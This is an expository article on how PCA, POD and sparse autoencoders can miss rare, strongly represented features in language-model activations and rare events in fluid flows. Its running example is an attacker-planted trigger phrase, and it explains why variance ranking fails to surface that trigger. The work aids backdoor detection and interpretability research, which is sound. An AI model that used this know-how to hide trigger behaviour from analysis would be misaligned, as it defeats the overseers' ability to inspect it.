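# Do variance-ranked decompositions miss rare but important features of model activations?

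## Activations, features and what it means to miss one

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that finds the directions along which data points vary most and ranks them by variance. Most people who use it keep the top few directions and drop the rest. Researchers apply it to many kinds of data, including fluid flows and the internal states of language models. Dropping the low-variance directions could discard something important, because something that happens once in a hundred thousand data points barely changes the overall variance, however much depends on it. In a language model, that could be the internal signal that a prompt contains a hidden trigger phrase. Whether variance ranking loses such signals, and whether other methods keep them, depends a good deal on how we define a signal and what counts as losing one.

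### Activations and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers called the activation for each token. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still a standard test case, this vector has 768 entries. Most language models are transformers, and each of their layers contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single token. Each component takes a running vector, called the residual stream, as input and adds its output to it. The vector after any layer is therefore the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all the components so far, a sum that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. At a given layer of GPT-2 small, a million tokens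 give a million points in a 768-dimensional space, and PCA and alternative methods decompose this cloud of points.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space. An active feature moves the activation along its direction by an amount called its magnitude (m), and the displacements of all active features add up. A feature's firing rate (p) is the share of tokens on which it is active.

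The assumption holds only in part. Barez and colleagues list representations that no single direction captures, and treat the linear picture as an approximation that works in some settings. They also define a feature more strictly, requiring that its activation both predict a concept and causally affect how the model expresses it. This requirement is reasonable in general, but it excludes features that the network represents and never uses, which matter when we ask whether variance tracks use.

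A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but text has far more properties than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not perpendicular, which is called superposition. They trained a small network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them, varying how often the features were active. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three, much as PCA might. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

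Features that share dimensions interfere with each other. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions lie 72° apart, so if two neighbours are both active at strength 1, a reading along the first gives 1.31 instead of 1 (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). The error is tolerable as long as few features fire at once. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a smaller case in which two features share one dimension, one pushing the value up and the other down, each active independently with probability p. A decoder that separates positive from negative values goes wrong only when both fire, and it recovers each feature with an R² of 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.99 when p is 0.01. The best linear decoder gets 0.5 at any p. Sharing causes little error when features are rare, so rare features are the ones to expect in shared directions. It is still a hypothesis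 that large language models represent features this way. Much of the evidence consists of single neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and Barez and colleagues point out that such neurons can arise without superposition.

### PCA, POD and sparse autoencoders

Suppose an activation had just two entries, and four tokens gave the points (7, 9), (1, 3), (5, 5) and (3, 7). PCA first centres the data by subtracting the mean, (4, 6), which leaves (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Next comes the covariance matrix, which holds the average square of each entry on its diagonal and the average product of the two entries off it:

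| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Entry 2 | 4 | 5 |

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the directions that it scales without turning. It sends (1, 1) to (9, 9), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 9, and it sends (1, −1) to itself, so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. Each eigenvalue equals the variance of the data along its eigenvector. The principal components are the eigenvectors ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest.

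Truncation means keeping only the first k components. With k = 1, the reconstruction reproduces 9 of the 10 units of variance, the most that any single direction can. This share, here 90%, is called the explained variance. The reconstruction recovers the first two tokens exactly but maps both the third and fourth to the mean, (4, 6), so the difference between them is lost. The explained variance would still be 90% even if the model's behaviour depended on that difference.

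Fluid dynamicists call the same procedure proper orthogonal decomposition (POD); *Modal Analysis of Fluid Flows* (2017) lists both among half a dozen names for one method. In POD, a data point is a snapshot of a flow and a component is a mode. If the snapshots record velocity, the eigenvalues measure kinetic energy, and the first few modes often hold nearly all of it. In the flow past a cylinder, according to the companion paper, *Modal Analysis of Fluid Flows* (2019), two modes capture 94.84% of the energy of the fluctuations and six capture 99.85%. *Data-driven scale identification in oscillatory dynamos* (2024) describes the common practice of keeping the modes above some energy threshold and discarding the rest as noise. This assumes that low-energy modes have little effect. Variance in activations doesn't even have the physical meaning of energy. It is a squared distance between lists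 of numbers, and later layers may amplify that distance or be unaffected by it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) treats features as directions. It is a small network trained to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, whose entries are called latents. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias and replaces negative results with zero, which gives each latent's activation on that token. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its activation and adds up the results. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation of the latents, and the penalty pushes most of their activations to zero. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. The directions need not be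 perpendicular, they can outnumber the dimensions, and they have no built-in ranking to truncate. But the squared error in the training objective is the same quantity that PCA minimises, and this affects which features get a latent.

### Rare, weak, low in variance, unimportant

People often confuse four properties of a feature when they argue about variance ranking. A rare feature has a low firing rate. A weakly represented feature has a small magnitude, so it hardly moves the activation even when active. A low-variance feature adds little to the spread of the activations, an amount that depends on both its firing rate and the square of its magnitude. An unimportant feature can be removed with little change to the model's output on the inputs where the feature is active. The five features below are invented, with numbers chosen to show that a feature can have some of these properties without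 the others.

| Feature | Firing rate | Magnitude | Variance it adds | Effect of removing it where active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of a document | 0.001 | 100 | 10 | large |
| The statement is true | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | large |
| The text is in English | 0.999 | 10 | 0.1 | large |
| Some formatting habit | 0.5 | 10 | 25 | none |
| A trigger phrase | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.001 | large |

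The start-of-document feature is rare but has high variance because its magnitude is very large. Language models contain something similar, called massive activations, which are extremely large values that appear on a few tokens in a few dimensions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in middle layers, 70% to 99.9% of the residual stream's variance lies along a single direction. The English feature is common and strong but has low variance, because in a corpus with almost no other language it shifts nearly every point by the same amount, and centring subtracts that shift.

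Truth is a good example of a property that is low in variance without being rare. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) took the direction that a probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled activations) had learned for telling true statements from false ones. On two tasks, this direction accounted for 1.01% and 0.67% of the variance, against 32.56% and 35.95% for the highest-variance direction perpendicular to it. A probe needs examples of both true and false statements, so truth can hardly have been rare in that data. These figures don't show whether the model uses the direction. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from the presence of a feature's value in the activation up to a full account of the mechanism, and a successful probe supports a claim near the bottom. Showing that a network uses a feature requires intervening on it, by removing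 or altering it, and observing the output.

Weakness and low variance are harder to separate, because a feature of magnitude m that switches on and off adds at most m²/4 to the variance. But a weak feature may lie along a high-variance direction, since under superposition other features can contribute most of the variance along that direction.

In real models, a direction can have high variance without being important. Quemy (2026) found in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* that two directions carry 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small's final layer. Holding the activations at their mean along both directions did not make the model's predictions worse. GPT-2 is an extreme case. In the final layers of Pythia and Qwen, two other model families, the variance spreads over many more directions, and those with the highest variance are roughly the same ones that most affect the output.

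*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) expresses the importance of a direction as its variance times its sensitivity, meaning how strongly the output responds to a push of fixed size. The formula is useful for distinguishing variance from importance, but it fits poorly with the paper's own results. The paper reports roughly uniform sensitivity across 768 dimensions, which by the formula would make importance follow variance, the opposite of what the paper finds. Quemy's measurements fit better with very uneven sensitivity. Pushes of equal size changed GPT-2's output distribution by 0.12 nats (a unit for the difference between two distributions) along the eight directions of highest variance, 0.56 along random directions, and 6.0 along directions chosen for their effect on the output.

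The trigger phrase in the last row is the kind of feature that variance ranking is criticized for missing. It is rare and low in variance, but strongly represented and decisive when it occurs. Its importance shows only on the inputs where it is active. Removing it would do close to zero damage on average over ordinary text, because 99,999 tokens in 100,000 never involve it. An experimenter who measures importance by average loss is therefore also measuring frequency.

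### Three ways to miss a feature

The simplest way to miss a feature is to never sample it. Quemy estimated covariances from 20,000 token positions, which is enough to find the leading directions. But if a feature fires on one token in 100,000, and its occurrences are independent, a sample of that size has an 82% chance of containing none. The 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used would contain about 80,000. Real occurrences cluster, however, and a trigger phrase invented by an attacker may not appear in any public corpus. If a feature had no effect on the sampled activations, no decomposition can recover it from them, and only different data would help.

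The second way to miss a feature is truncation. The feature occurs in the sample, but its direction lies mostly outside the components the analyst keeps. In the two-dimensional example, a feature that pointed along the first entry alone would sit at 45° to both components, so keeping one would preserve half of its squared length. A feature perpendicular to every kept component would be lost entirely. The remedy is to keep more components, up to all of them.

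A full PCA only rotates the coordinates, so 768 components reconstruct a 768-dimensional activation exactly, no matter which features are active or how rare they are. PCA can therefore lose information about a rare feature only if some components are dropped. Even with a full PCA, a researcher can still miss a feature, because there may be no single component that represents it.

If two features have perpendicular directions, fire independently, and have equal firing rates and magnitudes, the covariance matrix has two equal eigenvalues, and PCA can return any pair of perpendicular axes in their plane. One component may respond to either feature while the other distinguishes between them, so neither matches a single feature. Superposition makes this mismatch unavoidable. Five equally active features arranged in a pentagon spread their variance evenly over the plane, so PCA returns two arbitrary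 perpendicular axes. These explain 100% of the variance, but at most one can line up with a feature. Barez and colleagues list this among the limits of PCA, because its components must be orthogonal while the underlying features may overlap or occur together.

Keeping more components cannot fix this kind of miss, but labelled examples often can. A linear probe on all 768 component scores has the same information as a probe on the raw activation, so someone who already knows which inputs contain the feature loses nothing by working in PCA coordinates. But a researcher looking for unnamed features by inspecting one component at a time may never find it.

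## Why ranking by variance puts rare features last

### How much variance a feature adds

Suppose a feature switches on and off independently of everything else in the activation. When it is on, which happens on a fraction p of tokens, it moves the activation by m along its direction. Its average displacement is pm and its average squared displacement is pm². Variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so along its own direction the feature adds

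pm² − p²m² = p(1 − p)m².

For a rare feature, 1 − p is close to 1, so the formula is almost exactly pm². If the magnitude varies between firings, the average of m² over those firings replaces m².

In this example, a layer has 4,096 dimensions, a common width for models with around 7 billion parameters. Its activations consist of two perpendicular features plus random noise with a variance of 1 in each dimension. (In a real network, much of this noise would be other features.) The common feature has p = 0.5 and m = 2, so it adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1 to the variance. The rare feature has p = 0.00001 and m = 20, so it adds 0.00001 × 400 = 0.004. Although the rare feature is ten times as strong as the common one, it adds only 1/250 as much variance.

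The total variance is about 4,097, and the rare feature accounts for roughly a millionth of it. A reconstruction that omitted the feature would explain only 0.0001 percentage points less of the variance. On the tokens where the feature fires, though, it accounts for about 9% of the activation's squared length.

The rare feature is also much easier to detect on a single token, if we know its direction. The noise along any direction has a standard deviation of 1, so the rare feature shifts the activation by 20 standard deviations when it fires, and a cut-off at 10 would almost never misclassify a token. The best cut-off for the common feature is at 1, and it misclassifies about 16% of tokens. Variance ranks the common feature higher because it averages over all tokens, and the rare feature is absent from 99,999 in 100,000 of them. To add as much variance as the common feature, the rare one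 would need a magnitude of 316. In general, a feature that becomes a hundred times rarer has to become ten times stronger to keep its rank.

The same p(1 − p) term appears in genetics. Geneticists use a table with a row for each person and a column for each genetic marker, where each cell counts the copies of a variant that the person carries. Columns for rare variants have low variance, so before running PCA geneticists commonly divide each column by √(p(1 − p)), where p is now the variant's frequency; *Nonparametric approaches for population structure analysis* gives the formula. Patterson, Price and Reich (2006) report in *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis* that this scaling made known structure in real data clearer. The correction works because each variant has its own column. A rare feature in a language model is an unknown direction across all 4,096 entries, so we can't rescale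 it before finding it.

### How many tokens PCA needs

With unlimited data, PCA would rank the rare feature in this example second out of 4,096 directions. The true covariance matrix has an eigenvalue of 2 along the common feature, 1.004 along the rare one, and 1 in every other direction. But a researcher has to estimate the covariance matrix from a finite sample, and sampling error makes some directions look more variable than others even when they aren't.

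Random matrix theory predicts the size of this effect. If the data is pure noise with variance 1 in each of d dimensions, the eigenvalues computed from n samples spread between (1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))². With 4,096 dimensions and a million tokens, √(d/n) is 0.064, and the eigenvalues run from 0.876 to 1.132. So noise alone produces a direction whose variance appears to be 0.132 above its true value, 33 times what the rare feature adds.

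Statisticians study this situation with the spiked covariance model, which *Detecting Spectral Breaks in Spiked Covariance Models* (2024) describes as a low-dimensional signal plus noise that is equal in all directions. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005) proved the central result in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. The largest sample eigenvalue separates from the rest only if some true eigenvalue exceeds 1 + √(d/n), so a feature must add more than √(d/n) of variance, which is 0.064 here. The common feature easily exceeds this threshold, but the rare one falls short by a factor of 16.

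Baik and Silverstein (2004) showed in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* that a true eigenvalue α above the threshold produces a sample eigenvalue near α + (d/n)α/(α − 1), which is 2.008 for the common feature. The rare feature's eigenvalue of 1.004 is below the threshold, so it produces no sample eigenvalue that stands apart from the rest. PCA on a million tokens would give one eigenvalue near 2 and 4,095 between 0.876 and 1.132, just as it would if the rare feature did not exist.

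Solving for n shows that the number of tokens needed is d divided by the square of the added variance. The common feature needs about 4,100 tokens. The rare feature needs 4,096/0.004², or 256 million, by which point it has fired about 2,560 times. Since the added variance is close to pm², the number needed scales as d/(p²m⁴). Halving the firing rate quadruples it, and doubling the magnitude divides it by 16.

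Even at 256 million tokens, PCA has only begun to find the feature. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, derived how closely the direction that PCA finds matches the true one. They measured the match by the squared cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for perpendicular directions. Below the threshold it tends to 0. Applied to the rare feature, their formula gives the following:

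| Tokens | Squared cosine | Angle from the true direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 0 | 90° |
| 256 million | 0 | 90° |
| 512 million | 0.50 | 45° |
| 2.56 billion | 0.90 | 18° |

For the common feature, a million tokens already give 0.99. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses the term "eigenvector inconsistency" for this failure to settle on the right direction, and describes it as perhaps the least recognised of three known problems with PCA in high dimensions.

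These results hold in the limit of very large matrices, but they also describe modest ones well. Baik and Silverstein simulated 2,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions, with true eigenvalues of 3 and 4. Theory predicted sample eigenvalues of 3.75 and 4.67, and the simulation gave 3.78 and 4.59. Patterson and colleagues tested the threshold on simulated genetic data. They kept the number of people times the number of markers at about a million and varied how far two populations had diverged. They found no statistically significant structure below the predicted threshold and tended to find overwhelming significance above it.

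They also ran STRUCTURE, a program that sorts people into populations using an explicit genetic model instead of variance. It began to succeed at about the same level of divergence as PCA. Patterson and colleagues suspected that no method would do much better, and *Genetic Classification of Populations Using Supervised Learning* presents this as a conjecture that the threshold limits any method that works without labels. If that held for rare features too, only more data would help, not a better method. But the two simulated populations were equal in size, which matters a great deal because a rare feature is more like a population with 10 members in a sample of a million.

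### What the theorem assumes

Baik and colleagues proved their theorem for independent samples of complex-valued Gaussian data in which all but a fixed number of the true eigenvalues are equal. They only conjectured that the threshold is the same for real-valued data. Baik and Silverstein proved that the threshold holds for real-valued and non-Gaussian data, as long as the data is a linear mixture of identically distributed variables with a finite fourth moment. An on/off feature in Gaussian noise isn't such a mixture, because the feature and the noise have different distributions.

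The result of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi fits better because it allows any fixed pattern of signal on top of Gaussian noise, including 10 firings among a million tokens. Whether the rare feature crosses the threshold then depends on how many times it fires in the sample, not on its long-run rate. In a million tokens, it would have to fire about 160 times.

Tokens aren't independent either, since neighbouring tokens come from the same document and share a topic and style. Patterson and colleagues had a similar problem with neighbouring genetic markers, which people tend to inherit together. Correlation reduces the effective sample size, so they estimated a smaller effective number of markers to use in their test. The figure of 256 million is therefore probably too low for real text, though still far below the 8 billion activations Bricken and colleagues used.

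Assuming that the noise has equal variance in every direction causes the most trouble. Dey and Lee (2016), in *Asymptotic properties of Principal Component Analysis and shrinkage-bias adjustment*, point out that correlations between nearby markers violate this assumption in genetic data. Activations violate it badly. For example, Quemy found two dominant directions in GPT-2 small's final layer.

Bai and Yao (2008), in *Limit theorems for sample eigenvalues in a generalized spiked population model*, replaced the equal noise with a background whose variance can differ between directions. In their model, a feature's eigenvalue counts as a spike only if it lies outside the range of values that the background eigenvalues fill. Bai and Yao show that a spike too close to the background to separate at a given sample size eventually separates with more data. In one of their examples, the background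 variance is 1 in a third of the dimensions, 4 in another third and 10 in the rest. Along a direction with a background variance of 4, the rare feature would have an eigenvalue of 4.004, and their condition implies that it would take about 1.4 billion tokens to separate.

If the background variances fill a range with no gaps, an eigenvalue inside that range isn't a spike, however much data we collect. A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the background has a variance of 1.1 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the rare feature points at 45° to both. Without the feature, the first principal component lies along the axis with variance 1.1. Adding the rare feature turns this component towards the feature by only about 1°, even if we know the covariance matrix exactly. The common feature in the same position would turn it by 42°. The rare feature has so little effect because the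 difference in background variance, 0.1, is 25 times the variance it adds, so the background mostly determines the components' directions.

Real activations probably resemble this case much more than one with equal noise. A larger sample reduces sampling error, but a feature that adds 0.004 to an uneven background still has little effect on any component's direction.

### Why the feature stays mixed with others

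A feature that PCA doesn't isolate is still present, but spread across many components. In the million-token sample, 4,095 eigenvalues lie within an interval of width 0.256, so neighbouring ones differ by about 0.00006 on average. Sampling error easily reorders and rotates components whose variances are this close, which spreads the rare feature's direction over nearly all of them. Its displacement of 20 becomes about 20/√4,095, or 0.31, in each component, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so nobody inspecting the components one at a time would notice it.

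Because the feature is spread out, truncation removes it gradually. Keeping 1,024 of the 4,096 components preserves about a quarter of its squared length and leaves a displacement of 10, which a probe trained on labelled examples could still detect easily. Keeping 41 components leaves a displacement of 2, no larger than the common feature's. If the background variance is uneven, the loss depends on the feature's direction. The feature could survive almost whole if it lay among high-variance directions, or be lost as soon as truncation begins if it lay among low-variance ones.

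Requiring components to be perpendicular also mixes features in another way. Superposition gives features overlapping directions, so suppose the cosine of the angle between the rare and common features is 0.3 instead of 0. The first component follows the common feature, because that feature contributes most of the variance. When the rare feature fires, it moves the activation by 0.3 × 20 = 6 along this component, three times as far as the common feature does. A researcher who had named the component after the common feature would mistake the rare feature for an unusually strong instance of the common one. The rest of the rare feature is perpendicular to the first component and spreads over the other components as before.

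With superposition, there are also more features than components. PCA fits its leading components to whatever contributes most to the covariance, so a feature that adds 0.004 has almost no effect on them.

Common and strong features also get mixed across components. Patterson and colleagues analysed genetic data from Thailand, China and Japan, and the Japanese samples formed a distinct group in a plot of the first two components. Neither component distinguished them by itself, because the line separating the groups ran at an angle to both axes. This is easy to see in a two-dimensional plot, but no such plot can show a rare feature spread over thousands of components.

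### The evidence in higher moments

Covariance uses only the averages of the entries' squares and pairwise products. A rare, strong feature changes these averages very little, but it changes averages of higher powers much more. Kurtosis, for example, is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for Gaussian data, so statisticians usually subtract 3 and call the result excess kurtosis.

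The rare feature's firings raise the variance along its direction by only 0.4%, but they produce an excess kurtosis of about 1.6. Each firing adds about 20⁴ = 160,000 to the sum of fourth powers. At a firing rate of 0.00001, this adds 1.6 to the average, which is then divided by the squared variance of 1.008. The common feature has an excess kurtosis of −0.5 because two equally frequent values make a distribution flatter than a Gaussian.

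Suppose a researcher already knew the right direction and checked it against a million tokens. The excess variance of 0.004 would be less than three times the typical sampling error for Gaussian noise (0.0014), while the excess kurtosis of 1.6 would be more than 300 times the corresponding error (0.005). The tokens therefore contain plenty of evidence for the feature, but PCA discards it by reducing the data to a covariance matrix.

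This is also why the genetic conjecture doesn't carry over to rare features. A feature that was on half the time and added the same 0.004 to the variance would have an excess kurtosis of about −0.00003, far too small to detect. Looking beyond the covariance therefore gains very little when there are two equal populations, but it could gain a lot when a feature is rare.

Finding the direction by its kurtosis is harder than checking the kurtosis of a known direction. Independent component analysis does something like this by searching for directions along which the data looks least Gaussian, but a search over 4,096 dimensions will also find directions that look non-Gaussian by chance. An ordinary noise token has a length of about 64, so its projection onto a direction pointing straight at it is also about 64. The fourth power of that is about 17 million, which in a sample of a million tokens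 gives the direction an excess kurtosis of about 17. Every token therefore produces a spurious direction with about ten times the excess kurtosis of the rare feature.

The spurious excess kurtosis caused by single tokens shrinks as the sample grows, while the feature's stays at 1.6. The spurious values fall below 1.6 at around 10 million tokens. This rough comparison suggests that the fourth moment could reveal the feature with less than a twentieth of the data that the covariance needs. The advantage would be smaller on real activations, where many features are sparse. Many directions therefore have high excess kurtosis, and a value of 1.6 might not stand out.

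### Two objections

A full set of 4,096 PCA components keeps the rare feature's entire displacement of 20, so the case against variance ranking applies only to how people use the ranking.

A stronger version of the objection is that dropping components does little harm in practice. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. They projected a layer's activations onto the first k principal components, set the rest to zero, and ran the remaining layers on the result. A fairly small number of components recovered most of the performance. They call this behaviour fairly universal, and cite work that applied PCA to language model activations without much loss. The leading components of the proton-number embeddings also separated even numbers from odd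 ones, a distinction that binding energy depends on.

This is good evidence that high-variance components account for most of the model's performance on typical inputs. It is weak evidence about rare features, because Kitouni and colleagues measured average error on a dataset of 3,363 nuclei. A feature with a firing rate of 0.00001 would most likely not appear in a dataset of that size. By contrast, the feature that separates even from odd numbers has a firing rate near 0.5, where p(1 − p) is largest. In a language model, truncation could cause a wrong output on every token where the rare feature fires, yet reduce overall accuracy by only 0.001 percentage points.

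The other objection is that some rare features rank first. A feature with p = 0.001 and m = 1,000 adds about 1,000 to the variance, a thousand times as much as the common feature, although it is 500 times rarer. Language models do contain such features, the massive activations found on a few tokens. PCA also recovers them from little data. According to *Surprising Asymptotic Conical Structure in Critical Sample Eigen-Directions* (2013), PCA recovers a component when d/(nλ), where λ is the component's eigenvalue, approaches 0, and fails to recover it when the ratio grows without limit. For this feature, the ratio is about 0.0004 with 10,000 tokens.

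For small p, a feature's rank depends on how pm², the firing rate times the squared magnitude, compares with the variance of everything else in the activation, so rarity alone doesn't put a feature last. The table applies the threshold to several combinations of p and m, with the same 4,096 dimensions and equal noise. For the two features with magnitudes of 316 and 1,000, the formula gives fewer tokens than it takes on average to see the feature once, so the table lists the average wait for a first occurrence instead.

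| Firing rate | Magnitude | Variance added | Tokens before PCA begins to find it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.00001 | 316 | 1 | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 4,100 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 0.4 | 26,000 |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 0.004 | 256 million |
| 0.00001 | 2 | 0.00004 | 2.6 trillion |

Three of these features have the same firing rate of 0.00001, but the number of tokens they require ranges from 100,000 to 2.6 trillion. Magnitude has such a large effect because the variance depends on its square and the token count on its fourth power. Whether PCA misses a particular rare feature in a real model therefore depends on how strongly the model represents it, not only on how often it fires.

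## Rare events in fluid flows: energy against dynamical influence

### What energy ranking leaves out

Fluid dynamicists have a better reason than most for ranking directions by variance, because variance in velocity data measures kinetic energy. In *On the Physical Interpretation of Proper Orthogonal Decomposition and Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, Leask and McDonell (2019) point out two limits of POD, which uses this ranking. POD tends to mix overlapping processes in the same modes, as PCA does with features. Shuffling the snapshots also leaves the modes unchanged, so they contain no information about the order in which structures appear.

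That order matters for extreme events such as rogue waves and bursts of turbulence. Farazmand and Sapsis (2018), in *Extreme Events*, review how such events form in chaotic systems and how to predict them in real time. Both depend on what happens before the event. According to *Extreme Event Precursor Prediction in Turbulent Dynamical Systems via CNN-Augmented Recurrence Analysis* (2025), low-dimensional models may reproduce a system's average behaviour but often miss the rare instabilities that produce extreme events.

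### How a small disturbance grows

A two-variable system shows how a direction with very little energy can control one with a lot. Suppose the state of a flow has coordinates x and y that obey

dx/dt = −x + 40y

dy/dt = −2y.

Both coordinates eventually decay to zero. But if the system starts at x = 0 and y = 1, x first rises to 10 by time 0.69, and the energy x² + y² grows a hundredfold. This temporary increase is called transient growth. If the system starts at x = 1 and y = 0, the energy does not grow, and x falls to 0.5 over the same time.

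Now suppose small random pushes of equal strength keep disturbing both coordinates. Over a long run, x has 535 times the variance of y. The first POD mode lies 1.4° from the x-axis and explains 99.9% of the variance. Keeping only that mode would discard almost all of y, even though a push along y has 20 times as much effect on the later value of x as an equal push along x.

Blonigan, Farazmand and Sapsis (2018), in *Are extreme dissipation events predictable in turbulent fluid flows?*, looked for such a trigger in a simulated channel flow between two walls. The turbulence occasionally almost dies out. The flow then speeds up, becomes less stable and breaks into a burst that dissipates a great deal of energy. Blonigan and colleagues searched among likely states for the starting state whose kinetic energy would grow most over a set time. They counted a state as likely if it was a combination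 of the first 50 POD modes with coordinates ξ that satisfied Σ ξ²/λ ≤ 1, where λ is the variance along each mode.

These modes were computed with extra weight on the flow near the walls, where bursts begin. The first six held almost 80% of the energy, but the state found by the search relied most on modes 6 and 26, so keeping only the first six would have discarded mode 26. The search itself covered only the first 50 modes, which held at least 90% of the energy, so it would also have missed a trigger outside them.

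To test the trigger, Blonigan and colleagues measured the cosine between it and the current flow, and predicted an event whenever that value made one more likely than not. Each prediction covered a window that began one eddy turnover time ahead (the time scale of the largest eddies) and lasted ten turnover times. They correctly predicted 86.9% of the dissipation events and 94.7% of the uneventful cases. However, dissipation only had to exceed its average by one standard deviation to count as an event, which a Gaussian quantity does 16% of the time.

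### Tracing bursts back to their source

Blonigan and colleagues warned that even POD restricted to extreme events may miss the trigger, because the trigger may have little energy during those events. In *A conditional space-time POD formalism for intermittent and rare events*, Schmidt and Schmid (2018) partly avoid this problem by including the time before each event. They studied loud bursts of sound from a hot supersonic jet, using 10,000 simulation snapshots.

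They recorded the pressure at one point outside the jet, found the moments when its absolute value peaked, and kept the 200 largest peaks. Around each peak they cut out a window of 300 snapshots, half of them before it. They then joined the snapshots in each window into one long vector, so each data point was a short film of a burst. Their method, conditional space-time POD, finds the film φ that maximises

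λ = (average of ⟨q, φ⟩² over the selected bursts) / ⟨φ, φ⟩.

Here q is the film of one burst, and the angle brackets denote the sum, over space and time, of the pointwise product of two films. Schmidt and Schmid gave zero weight to the core of the jet, where strong pressure fluctuations would otherwise have dominated the sum.

Applying POD to films can keep the low-energy start of a burst in an energy ranking. Suppose every burst starts with a displacement of 0.1a in one direction and ends with a displacement of 10a in another, where a varies from burst to burst. The start has only 1/10,000 of the energy of the end, so POD on separate snapshots would rank its direction very low. But the two displacements always occur in the same proportion, so a single space-time mode contains both, and its early frames show how the burst began.

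In the jet data, the leading mode's eigenvalue was about 40% larger than the next, and the remaining eigenvalues fell off slowly. So the bursts had a typical form but varied a lot around it. The leading mode began as a small packet of waves near the nozzle, visible 100 snapshots before the peak, and grew into a burst that left the jet at a distinct angle.

Schmidt and Schmid checked this against the equations of motion by linearising them around the average flow and computing which initial disturbance would gain the most energy. This disturbance's energy grew by a factor of 231, and its evolution closely resembled the leading mode. They suggest that a burst starts when turbulent fluctuations happen to line up with this disturbance.

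This is good evidence about how a typical burst begins, but it doesn't show how often the same wave packet appears without causing a burst. Schmidt and Schmid describe prediction as a possibility but didn't test it. They also didn't run ordinary POD on the same data, so we don't know how much conditioning improved the result. The bursts weren't very rare either. The 200 windows contain 60,000 frames cut from 10,000 snapshots, so each snapshot appears in about six windows on average.

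The method also works less well when events differ from one another. *Sparse flow reconstruction methods* (2024) applied it to pressure spikes in an aircraft engine inlet. The first mode averages over all events, which smooths out the dynamics when the events vary widely, so the paper examined the second mode in detail instead.

### POD computed only on events

Ordinary POD can represent rare events well if the dataset contains nothing else. Mohamad, Cousins and Sapsis (2018), in *A probabilistic decomposition-synthesis method for the quantification of rare events*, studied rogue waves, which can form when a group of ocean waves focuses its energy into a smaller space. They ran eight sets of simulations, using wave groups of different heights and lengths that all focused, and took snapshots during the focusing. POD on these snapshots gave 14 modes that reproduced the focusing well across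 a range of heights and lengths.

Mohamad and colleagues used this small model to find which wave groups grow into extreme waves, then combined this with how often such groups occur in a random sea. The resulting distribution of wave heights agreed well with 10,000 direct simulations and took a fraction of the computation. In the most extreme cases, large waves were many orders of magnitude more common than linear theory predicts.

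POD suited this problem because the focusing groups hardly moved relative to the modes and behaved alike, so a few modes could describe them all. The variance in the dataset also came from focusing rather than from the ordinary sea. Mohamad and colleagues assume that rare events have a negligible effect on background statistics, and for the same reason POD on ordinary snapshots would rank those events low.

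They could build such a dataset only because they already knew which simulations would produce the event. Earlier work had shown that a group's height and length determine whether it focuses.

### Weighting directions by their influence

Another remedy is to change the ranking itself. *Uncovering Extreme Event Mechanisms for Prediction and Control with Sensitivity-Balanced Projections* (Zolman, Mokbel and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called CoBRAS, which accounts for how strongly each direction affects the future. The analyst chooses a quantity of interest, such as the rate of energy dissipation, and how long to follow it. At many sampled states, a program computes the gradient of the quantity's future values with respect to the current state, using backpropagation as in neural network training.

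CoBRAS puts the states in the columns of a matrix X and the gradients in the columns of a matrix Y. It then computes the singular value decomposition of YᵀX, whose entries are the inner products of gradients with states. A direction contributes a lot only if the states vary along it and the future depends on it. The decomposition gives two sets of modes. The Ψ modes convert a state into a few coordinates, and the Φ modes rebuild an approximate state from those coordinates. POD uses the same modes for both steps.

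The two-variable system shows why it helps to use separate modes for identifying the state and reconstructing it. If the quantity of interest is the value of x after 0.69 time units, its gradient is (0.5, 10), and the Ψ mode points the same way, 87° from the x-axis. The Φ mode is only 2.4° from the x-axis, almost in line with the first POD mode. CoBRAS therefore uses mostly y to identify the system's state, and reconstructs mostly x.

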